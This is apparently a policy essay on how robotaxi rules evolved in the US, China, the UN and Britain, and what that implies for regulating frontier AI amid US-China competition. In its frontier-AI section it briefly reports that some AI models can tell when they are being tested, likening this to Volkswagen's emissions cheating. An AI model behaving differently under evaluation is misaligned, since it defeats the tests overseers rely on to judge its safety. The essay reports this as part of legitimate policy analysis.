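The largest gap in the American rules is still the lack of a federal driving test for automated vehicles. In its last days the Biden administration proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have given companies a route to exemptions if they reported more data and submitted to independent assessment. Carmakers said the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits of joining, while safety groups wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA withdrew it in June 2026. The agency's stated reason was that few companies would join, not competition with China.

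NHTSA says it will write performance standards instead. It is putting $5 million into a three-year consortium to gather data for them, and Morrison told Reuters he expected the first standards before the end of the Trump administration. That is optimistic, since three years from July 2026 is July 2029, and the administration ends that January. Sidley notes that the work has not yet reached the proposal stage and doubts that this administration will finish it. The ten-for-one order may slow it further, because a demanding new standard would have to be offset by repeals elsewhere.

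Meanwhile the agency has been pressing companies over specific failures. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, whose cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or failing to respond to obstacles. In July it wrote to companies about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing police and firefighters. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that officials were drafting requirements for how the cars behave, in response to such domestic mishaps. A regulatory race would be expected to loosen requirements instead.

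### Congress and the cap

Congress could change the rules more than NHTSA has. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the SELF DRIVE Act as potentially the first federal statute devoted to driverless-car safety. The bill would let manufacturers leave out manual controls, limit what states and cities may regulate, and direct NHTSA to write safety rules for driverless cars. A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, though she expected an eventual agreement.

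A less contentious bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, passed the full committee 48 to 1, according to CongressDocket. It would give NHTSA a year to decide each exemption request. Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote* reports that it would also ban imports from manufacturers controlled by a "foreign adversary", so the provision most directly about China would keep Chinese cars out. Neither bill is known to have become law by December 2026.

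Of the proposals, a higher exemption cap would matter most for safety. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*, a trade article, reports that a draft from the committee's chairman would raise the cap from 2,500 cars a year to 90,000. This idea also predates the framework. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on it.

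If a company's exempt cars each drove 50,000 miles a year and were twice as deadly as human drivers, a fleet of 2,500 would cause between one and two extra deaths a year, and a fleet of 90,000 would cause about 56. NHTSA would notice the problem sooner with the larger fleet, but it would also have more cars to take off the road. A cap that rose with the miles a company had driven safely would fit the evidence better than a single high cap.

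### Uber leaves California

American states compete for the same companies under the same federal rules, so their history is the closest thing to an experiment on regulatory competition in driverless cars. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel but without California's testing permit. The permit cost $150, and twenty companies already held one. Uber argued that it needed no permit because cars requiring human supervision were not autonomous. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked its cars to Arizona, which required no permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them and said that California "puts the brakes on innovation".

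California kept its permit requirement after Uber left. Uber then applied for a permit and was back in San Francisco with two cars by March 2017. California later allowed tests with nobody at the wheel, under rules that took effect in April 2018, but it had published a draft of that change in September 2016, before its dispute with Uber.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and the operator was looking at a phone. The board blamed the operator's inattention and Uber's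 weak safety practices, and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor.

California's rules might not have prevented the death in Tempe, because they required a trained test driver in the car, and the Uber car had one. The states differed more in what companies had to disclose. California made companies publish how often a human had to take over. Arizona did not, and the public learned only after the crash, when the *New York Times* obtained company documents, that Uber had been struggling to average 13 miles between interventions. Waymo averaged about 5,600 in California. Takeover counts are a crude measure, and California abandoned them in 2026, but a gap that wide would have been worth knowing about before the crash.

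Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing, and in May the company closed its Arizona operation and dismissed about 300 people. The suspension covered only Uber, and the state's safety standard stayed about the same. Less than three weeks before Herzberg's death, Ducey had signed an order allowing tests with nobody in the car as long as the company certified that it met certain conditions, and in 2021 the legislature put a similar system into law. The board had recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks of testing and have experts review it. The 2021 law instead requires a company's own statement that it meets the conditions and a plan for dealing with the police.

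### Cruise and the states since

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars in every state. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report with NHTSA that left out the dragging. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

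California acted against Cruise, one of only two large robotaxi companies in the country, when a state that feared losing the industry might have hesitated. The industry stayed. Waymo expanded in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Owens counted 30 companies with permits to test in California in June 2025. The most likely reason companies put up with the state's rules is the size of its market.

Texas started at the other extreme, with a 2017 law that stopped its cities from regulating driverless cars and required little of companies beyond insurance and compliance with traffic law. In 2025, as Waymo and Tesla were building up services in Austin, the legislature required companies to get state authorisation before running driverless cars commercially, and gave the state's motor vehicle department power to suspend it. California opened its roads to driverless trucks in April 2026 while strengthening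 its enforcement powers. These changes have brought the two states' rules closer together, while Arizona's have hardly changed.

Elsewhere the dispute is mostly about jobs and competitors' products. Axios reports that unions have helped defeat bills in many states, and that Uber wants laws requiring networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers. It also reports that a New Jersey bill would require at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which would shut out Tesla's camera-only service. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that a revised bill in Washington, D.C., would cap each operator at 200 cars and give ride-hailing drivers the right to organise.

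### How safe the cars have been

The best independent comparison covers only Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had happened, then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 crashes to decide which ones a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. About 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with nobody driving.

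| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers, same areas and years |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives two crash rates, and Waymo's is 68% lower than the other. Its rate of crashes with injuries is 81% lower. The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone.

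The weakest step in the study is the judgment of crash severity, because the researchers had to rely on descriptions that the companies wrote. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, 139 more than the study counted. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the crashes they set aside and every one of those had involved a driverless Waymo, which is hard to believe. People also fail to report around half of all crashes, so the human rate is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

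The reduction varies by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the figure was 4% higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain San Francisco's figure. Its larger objection is that human drivers are too low a standard. That objection has some force against a 68% reduction, though less than it would against a 10% reduction.

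In 2025, Waymo researchers reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than with human drivers, over 56.7 million miles. This is some evidence against the worry that a better average could hide a higher risk to pedestrians, though it comes from the company itself. Neither study covers enough miles to support firm conclusions about deaths. Crash counts also leave out robotaxis that block fire engines or drive past stopped school buses, the failures that have most concerned NHTSA.

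A crash rate is available only for Waymo, because the federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes in the study and Zoox had 10, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether those numbers are high or low. Waymo's good record is little evidence of how safe the Cybercab is.

### Parts and evidence

Judged by timing, competition with China explains little of the loosening, because most of the federal changes had appeared in NHTSA's research, GM's petitions or earlier bills years before April 2025. The clearest exception is the testing exemption, where the rule itself favoured foreign factories. Competition may also have shortened Zoox's wait. The direction of the changes also counts against a race, because China froze new robotaxi permits and moved to a mandatory safety standard in 2026, while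 Washington was loosening its rules.

The changes were mostly to equipment rules, exemptions and reporting. The required level of safety did not fall, partly because no federal rule had ever set one for driving. The gear display and the brake pedal are obsolete in these cars, and the planned mirror rule shows that NHTSA can drop a part but keep its purpose. The wipers are a small exception.

The crash-reporting changes are more serious because they reduce what outsiders can know. Teoh and colleagues needed accounts of each crash to compare Waymo with human drivers. If companies use the order to keep those accounts confidential, nobody outside NHTSA will be able to repeat the study for the larger fleets of 2026. That would matter much more than having fewer reports of minor scrapes.

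NHTSA could fix the gaps in its crash reporting through a planned rule that would make the reporting order largely permanent. IIHS has already asked for a better data system. Requiring every company to report its driverless miles would add one number to a form, and publishing the written accounts of crashes would take even less work. If the agency makes the 2025 version permanent unchanged, the United States will have weakened its evidence on robotaxi safety just as the fleets become large enough to need it. Tesla's complaints would be a more likely cause than anything China approved.

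## Robotaxis in China and at the United Nations: rules tightened during the race

China's national government tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles in 2026. American officials who want faster approvals usually assume that China is ahead because it requires less of its companies, which is partly true of some Chinese cities.

### Permits city by city

Ministries in Beijing set the general terms for driverless cars, and local governments decide which companies may operate where. Shanghai's 2021 rules on connected vehicles list four stages: road tests, demonstrations, "demonstration operation" and commercial operation. In the third stage, a company can generally charge passengers before it has full commercial approval.

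Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, publishes unusually exact thresholds, which are listed in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled with the help of language models and checked with experts in China. A company must test for 15,000 km in the district before it can leave the driver's seat empty, and for another 8,000 km without a driver before its first driverless demonstration. California requires 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) for each phase, five to ten times as much. Pingshan is stricter about reporting crashes. It requires a first report within 12 hours, or within one hour for the most serious crashes, while the American federal order allows five days even for a death.

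China allowed paid driverless rides after Phoenix and shortly after San Francisco. In June 2022, California let Cruise charge for night-time driverless rides in part of San Francisco. Two months later, Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu, the search company whose Apollo Go is China's largest robotaxi service, charge for driverless rides.

Chinese cities have been quicker to let services grow. Apollo Go's service area in Wuhan covers 3,000 square kilometres, about twice the area of Greater London, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Chinese cities also admit newcomers sooner. The carmaker Xpeng had only recently begun testing its robotaxi on public roads in the spring of 2026, and China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that by late October it had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. Zoox began driving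 its car on American public roads in 2023 but did not get federal permission to charge passengers until July 2026, partly because of the car's missing controls.

The national government has moved more slowly than the cities. Its 2023 pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 cars required each model to get product approval before going on the road and a safety officer to sit in the driver's seat, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). China conditionally approved its first two Level 3 models in 2025 (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). Germany and Nevada had already approved a Level 3 model from Mercedes.

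Chinese cities compete with each other much as American states do. Shanghai's action plan of January 2026 aims to make the city a world leader in high-level automated driving by 2027, with more than six million passenger trips. Smaller cities are competing too, sometimes with inexperienced companies. Hello, best known for renting out bicycles, began a trial service in Zhuzhou in August 2025. FintecDaily reports that in November one of its cars did not stop immediately after a collision, and in December another pulled a pedestrian underneath it. The service stopped only after the second accident.

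### The night the cars stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in the streets of Wuhan. Police provisionally blamed a system fault and reported no injuries. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an operator and was told to get out. Another said that the emergency line kept hanging up and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). Hu's *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* cites local media reports that some people were stuck for nearly two hours.

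Each car may have stopped as designed because it could not continue safely. One industry source told Chinese media that this was probably what had happened. Stopping is usually sensible for a single car, but a hundred cars stopping at once can block ambulances. Waymo had a smaller version of the problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. A regulator that tests one car at a time would probably miss this kind of failure.

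The suspension of robotaxi permits, the best-known part of the government's response, was reported from anonymous sources. In late April, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report, said that regulators had stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities, though existing services outside Wuhan mostly continued. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The official account, in Hunan Provincial Government's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), mentions a nationwide self-inspection but no suspension.

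| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| A system fault probably stopped the cars | Wuhan police, provisionally |
| Three ministries ordered local governments to inspect their own pilots on 14 April | The government |
| Regulators froze new Level 4 permits nationwide | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
| The safety review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
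| Xpeng and Volkswagen received new permits in October | The two companies |
| What caused the fault | Nobody had published an explanation by early September |

The report of a freeze is plausible because it fits the official inspection order and Baidu's long absence from Wuhan. Bloomberg reported that regulators had already paused permits for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. That pause was meant to calm the public, so a freeze in China is not always a judgement about safety.

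Rule-making continued during the 2026 freeze. On 6 May, Chongqing's city government (2026) issued rules for testing automated cars on motorways. Shenzhen amended its law on connected vehicles the same month. The city lowered barriers to entry and would explore opening all its roads to robotaxis, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The company Momenta received one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen.

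Baidu's cars were back in three outlying districts of Wuhan by August. A city transport bureau official told reporters in April that the findings would be made public, but five months later neither the cause nor the repairs had been disclosed. Instead, Baidu updated the notice in its app, which says the technology is still being tested and lists network failure among the known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. Other robotaxi companies may have the same weakness, but they cannot check for it without a published cause. The public learned far more about what went wrong in Cruise's 2023 accident.

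### The mandatory standard

China published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry announced it on 4 August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The ministry had put a draft out for comment in February, before the outage in Wuhan, so the outage cannot have prompted the standard.

The new mandatory standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, which covered how a system should drive, what it should do when it cannot continue, and how it should communicate with people. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes three checks under the new standard: assessors review the company's safety management, audit its safety case, and have independent laboratories test the car in simulation, on a track and on the road.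 The system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human.

Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, report that a 17-page appendix sets out what the safety case must contain, including the system's architecture, the risks its makers have identified and what they have done about them. LexisNexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists the changes in the final draft, including new requirements for testing the safety case and separate technical requirements for Level 4. The rules have therefore tightened mainly in the proof they require from carmakers, who could previously describe their systems in their own way but must now submit them to outside assessors.

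A separate mandatory standard on data recording has applied since January 2026. In September the Supreme People's Court said that judges may order companies to hand over complete records when needed to establish the cause of a crash. A draft traffic law, first read in August, would make the manufacturer answer for traffic violations that occur while the car is driving itself, unless the manufacturer can show that the system was not responsible.

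The final standard also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, but the most specific staffing numbers are in city rules. Shanghai's new measures, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer for each driverless test or demonstration car. With approval, one officer can supervise up to three cars. If a car breaks down and cannot continue, the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes. This would have helped a single stranded passenger in Wuhan, but a company with 100 stopped cars would have to send people to as many as 100 places at once. The published summaries of the rules mention no requirement to prepare for that.

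### Driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash

China has also tightened its rules for cars that a person must supervise. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three students. Xiaomi said the driver-assistance system was steering the car at 116 km/h as it approached roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle, and the driver took over only seconds before the car hit a barrier.

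In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver-assistance systems as autonomous driving and to stop using customers to test unfinished software. That month, American officials loosened crash-reporting rules for the same kind of system.

AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that a binding standard for these systems will apply from 1 January 2027. The standard covers what the systems must do, how they record data and how carmakers train users. The Xiaomi crash explains this tightening much better than anything a foreign government did.

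### Two UN texts and two kinds of promise

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two similar sets of rules for automated driving. Both require a manufacturer to produce a safety case, have an audited safety management system, monitor its cars after sale and fit them with a data recorder. The forum needed two texts because its members belong to two agreements.

Under the 1958 agreement, a country that applies a UN regulation must accept type approvals that other participating countries issue under it. For example, if Japan approves a car under the new Regulation No. 185, every other country that applies the regulation must accept that approval. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement.

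China and the United States both belong to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. Its members establish global technical regulations, in this case No. 26, and then consider adopting them domestically. According to NHTSA's notice on the draft, a country that decides it cannot adopt the text is expected to explain why to the forum in writing.

| | Belongs to | What it must do now |
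|---|---|---|
| United States | 1998 agreement | Consider No. 26 through its own rule-making, and explain in writing if it does not adopt it |
| China | 1998 agreement | The same, and its ministry says that GB 44721-2026 already covers the core of No. 26 |
| European Union | Both | Accept other members' approvals if it applies No. 185, and fit the new text to its own 2022 rules |

American delegates praised the text in Geneva, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy it into law. One obstacle is that federal car-safety standards must be specific and objective, while a safety case is an argument that an official has to judge. The main American carmakers' group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), supported adopting the text but said that several issues needed serious consideration before the country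 could implement it. A government can therefore vote for a common standard in Geneva without having to change its own rules.

### When the same text gives different answers

The main criticism of the UN rules, which the drafters do not dispute, is that they set no numerical pass-or-fail limits for driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. One requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which leaves the assessor to decide what counts as causing one.

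Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres in front of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h. The robotaxi reacts in half a second, and on a dry road it stops after 19 metres. On a wet road, where it brakes a quarter less sharply, it needs 23 metres and hits the child at about 22 km/h. A careful human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the child at 50 km/h on either road.

One authority might approve the robotaxi because it drives better than a careful human on any surface. Another might accept the dry-road test without asking about rain, and a third might refuse approval until the car slows down near parked vehicles in wet weather. All three could be applying the same text correctly, but children would be safest in the third country.

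Fixed limits have weaknesses too. Volkswagen's diesel cars met a numerical emissions limit in the laboratory because their software recognised the test, but they polluted far more on the road. A safety case can cover situations that no published test includes, and an assessor can ask about them, but this works well only if the assessor is capable and willing to refuse approval.

This matters most under the 1958 agreement, because one country's assessor decides for the others. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that merely receive approvals. The British delegate replied that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A manufacturer could look for the least demanding authority, as critics said carmakers did in Europe before the diesel scandal.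 The EU responded by giving the European Commission power to test cars itself and fine manufacturers. The UN agreement has no body with these powers.

China has dealt with the problem by adding to the common UN text. Its delegate told the January meeting that the national rule would contain more detailed provisions, and China now requires independent laboratory tests. The 1998 agreement lets members keep stricter rules of their own. The UN text is therefore a vague minimum, and countries that have adopted it can still differ widely in what they accept as proof.

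The forum intends to develop the rules further. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, called them the beginning of an evolving framework. In November, China, the United States, the EU, Britain and three other members jointly proposed a second phase, with final drafts due by January 2029. The proposal covers a review of the existing provisions but does not commit anyone to numerical limits.

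### Britain brings its pilots forward

Britain brought forward part of its timetable but kept its safety test. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The full system for authorising vehicles was not due until the second half of 2027, but in June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small pilots of taxi-like services with no safety driver from spring 2026. It also predicted 38,000 new jobs in the industry by 2035.

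Competition for investment is a reasonable explanation for the earlier date. The required level of safety did not change, but companies could start before the system for checking compliance was ready. The risk depends on the pilot permits, which can include conditions and need the local licensing authority's consent.

Baidu, one of the best-known foreign entrants, has moved cautiously so far. It began road tests in the London borough of Brent on 28 July 2026 with safety staff in the cars. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reports that Baidu and its partner Lyft hope to carry the public in 2027, but have no confirmed date and still need regulatory approval.

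### Whether China was responding to America

The United States began to relax its rules in April 2025. Over the following eighteen months, China made its voluntary standard mandatory and wrote a binding one for driver assistance, so the timing does not support the idea that American loosening weakened Chinese standards. Earlier plans explain much of this tightening, since the 2024 text was already the basis for the new standard. The reported freeze followed a breakdown that people across the country could see on social media, so its cause was domestic.

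The content of China's changes also counts against a race to the bottom. China raised its standard of proof and, for the first time, required manufacturers nationwide to meet a set level of driving safety. The freeze affected only the pace of the rollout and lasted about three months. Overall, China tightened its rules while the United States loosened its own. Shenzhen's lower barriers to entry are an exception, which could reflect competition between Chinese cities.

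Competition may even have helped to raise Chinese standards. Baidu is testing in London and Switzerland, and a safety case that already meets a Chinese rule based on the UN text should need less new work to satisfy a foreign regulator. SESEC also expects the standard to raise the cost of entry for "underprepared players", which would help established companies at home. Prestige is another possible motive. Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Chinese report, credits China in its headline with leading the work, although six governments led it jointly. None of this shows that officials tightened the standard to compete, but a government can evidently win credit for writing a strict rule as well as for approving a car early.

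China still wants to deploy automated cars quickly. In September 2026 nine central agencies set a goal of large-scale use by 2030, with safety well above that of human drivers. The new standard has not yet taken effect, and how strict it is in practice will depend on how often assessors reject a car. Outsiders will find that hard to judge, because China has no public crash database like the one that let researchers compare Waymo with human drivers.

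### Why Chinese caution carries little weight in Washington

If American officials were matching China's pace, the freeze in China that Bloomberg reported in April 2026 should have reduced the pressure on them to hurry. Yet NHTSA granted Zoox's commercial exemption in July, and American policy did not noticeably slow. Officials could reply that they expected the freeze to be short, and it was. But the stricter Chinese standard that followed is permanent, and it has not been used to argue for a stricter American one.

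The Chinese standard cannot spread to American rules through trade either. Hu notes that no foreign company has entered China's robotaxi market, and the United States restricts Chinese software in connected cars. Without Chinese customers, American robotaxi companies have no reason to build to GB 44721-2026. Chinese and American companies are more likely to face the same strict rule in a third country. Waymo and Baidu both want to carry passengers in London, where each will have to satisfy the British test whatever its own government requires.

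## What the three histories imply for frontier AI rules

Baidu needs British approval before its robotaxis can carry passengers in London, but Londoners can use a chatbot that runs in an American or Chinese data centre, usually without any British official having examined it. People nonetheless argue about rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, much as they argue about rules for robotaxis. Officials and companies say that strict rules at home will let China take the lead.

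### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has an unassailable lead. Abiri argues that this belief leaves every country less safe. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this belief in 2025 when he said America should beat China by out-innovating it, without "European-style regulations". Companies make the same argument. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them.

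Once officials treat safety rules as a threat to national survival, they find it very hard to support them. They also refuse international limits, because a rival might ignore them. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments including the United States and China signed in 2023, is to meet again. Each country gives up safeguards to get ahead, and all of them face more dangerous technology as a result.

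Abiri says the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if getting there first makes a country safer. On the first point, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Developers publish many models openly, researchers change employers, and it gets cheaper every year to match an older model.

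These figures support a weaker claim than the one Abiri makes. A gap in votes doesn't measure a gap in time, and a small difference in score could still mean many months of work. On MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but by then the best models were close to the highest achievable score, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

The evidence that rules need not slow developers is mixed. Britain's financial regulator ran a sandbox for new products that cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which firms to admit and may have picked the promising ones. Abiri also cites the faster drug reviews that followed the FDA's 1992 reforms, but those reforms introduced the deadlines that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn linked to more safety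 withdrawals.

Abiri answers the security question for three periods. In the near term, deregulation removes checks on cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation. Later, models could help small groups develop biological weapons just as governments drop safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, countries could race to build systems that nobody controls.

Abiri's first and third points partly conflict. If rivals catch up within months, a strict American rule also can't keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long. Abiri's case is therefore strongest for safeguards that work no matter who built the model. A company that makes DNA, for example, can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer used an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook.

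### The case for protecting a lead

The opposing argument is that a national lead in AI is worth more than a lead in air taxis. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian governments were using AI for military and surveillance purposes, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Senate in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security, but that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. People who hold this view can still take the risks seriously, because they think the safest outcome is for a careful country to develop powerful AI first.

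The argument depends on whether a short lead can grow. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B and both improve at the same pace. A's models then become good enough to triple the speed of its AI research. In the six months before B reaches the same point, A makes 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace. B then speeds up too and remains six months behind, but the gap in capability has tripled. A six-month lead is therefore enough if those 18 months of progress include something decisive, such as a way to disable an opponent's computer networks.

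The lead would not grow in this way if B could copy A's results with fewer resources than A used to find them. Abiri quotes two philosophers, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Nobody has settled which effect is larger, and the Chatbot Arena figures cannot settle it because they cover a period before AI did much of the research.

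Even a valuable lead does not justify dropping every rule. A review between finishing a model and selling it delays the developer's income, but researchers can start on the next model in the meantime. A duty to report incidents would hardly affect a lead, whereas a limit on how fast a company may train models would directly reduce it.

### What the machines had that frontier AI may lack

Four features helped decide how rules for the three machines turned out:

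| | Small drones | Air taxis | Robotaxis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local approval before use | Only for riskier flights | Yes | Yes, in many places | In China, for public services, but seldom elsewhere |
| Visible accidents with a known cause | Usually | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Accepted way to measure safety | No, because nobody knows the hours flown | Yes, though regulators disagree on the number | Crashes per mile, where companies disclose mileage | No |
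| Foreign buyers who check | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | The EU, in part |

Arizona's lax rules for Uber endangered people in Arizona, but they did not allow Uber to test cars in California, which kept its permit requirement. Frontier models can cause harm across borders, because someone in a country with lax rules can use a model to attack a hospital's computers in a country with strict ones.

In the two-regulator game, a country that loosened its rule gave up one unit of protection for its residents. If half the harm from a lax rule falls abroad, the country gives up only half a unit, and its net gain from loosening rises from 1 unit to 1.5. In this respect, frontier AI is more like climate change than robotaxis are. Neumayer expected regulatory chill to be worst for problems like climate change.

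A government can order a company to stop serving a model to its residents, but it can do little about downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. If a regulator finds a fault in a robotaxi, the company can update every car, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Abiri reports that developers released 65.7% of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and other developers quickly built on it.

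Harm involving a frontier AI model may be harder to trace than a self-driving car failure. When Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, passengers filmed them and regulators reportedly froze permits within weeks. When an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, investigators could reconstruct the last 5.6 seconds before the crash from the car's records. A hospital hit by a cyberattack sees the damage but may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. The company that runs the model may have records of the conversation, but there may be none if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

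Governments have therefore begun to ask companies for reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that a new White House task force had told AI companies to report incidents. But a company can report only what it notices, and it has a commercial reason to interpret the duty narrowly. Cruise omitted from a federal crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, even though there were witnesses and video.

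The FAA and EASA could argue over 10^-8 versus 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour because they agreed on what a catastrophic failure was and on counting flight hours. AI regulators have no agreed unit for measuring safety. Tests can show that a model is able to find a software flaw, but not how likely someone is to use that ability to do serious damage. Researchers have also found that some models can often tell when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could in emissions laboratories.

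Expert judgement is a poor substitute for direct evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to deploy AI and release unsafe systems. The experts put the chance that this would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% (confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell below 10% if governments and companies took practical steps.

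The survey is useful evidence that informed people take the race seriously. But the interval describes how much the experts' average might vary, so even a narrow one would not show that the average is right. The two thresholds also differ greatly, since a financial crash could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Estimates like these would not be enough for an aviation regulator to certify an aircraft.

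European and Canadian regulators held up Boeing's aircraft and forced improvements. The EU has comparable powers over AI. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, order the developer to withdraw it and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Few other importing countries have the staff to check a frontier model themselves, and a country that relies on the developer's own tests is like a small aviation authority that accepts a Chinese or American certificate.

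The robotaxi history is a reason not to overstate the importance of this feature. No foreign regulator validated Waymo's service, yet California kept requiring permits and China raised its standard.

### Whether Europe's rules spread

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the best-known forecast that Europe's AI rules would spread. They expected some companies to sell the European version of a product elsewhere and some governments to copy parts of the law. They thought both were likely for parts of the Act, and much more likely than a comparable American or Chinese effect.

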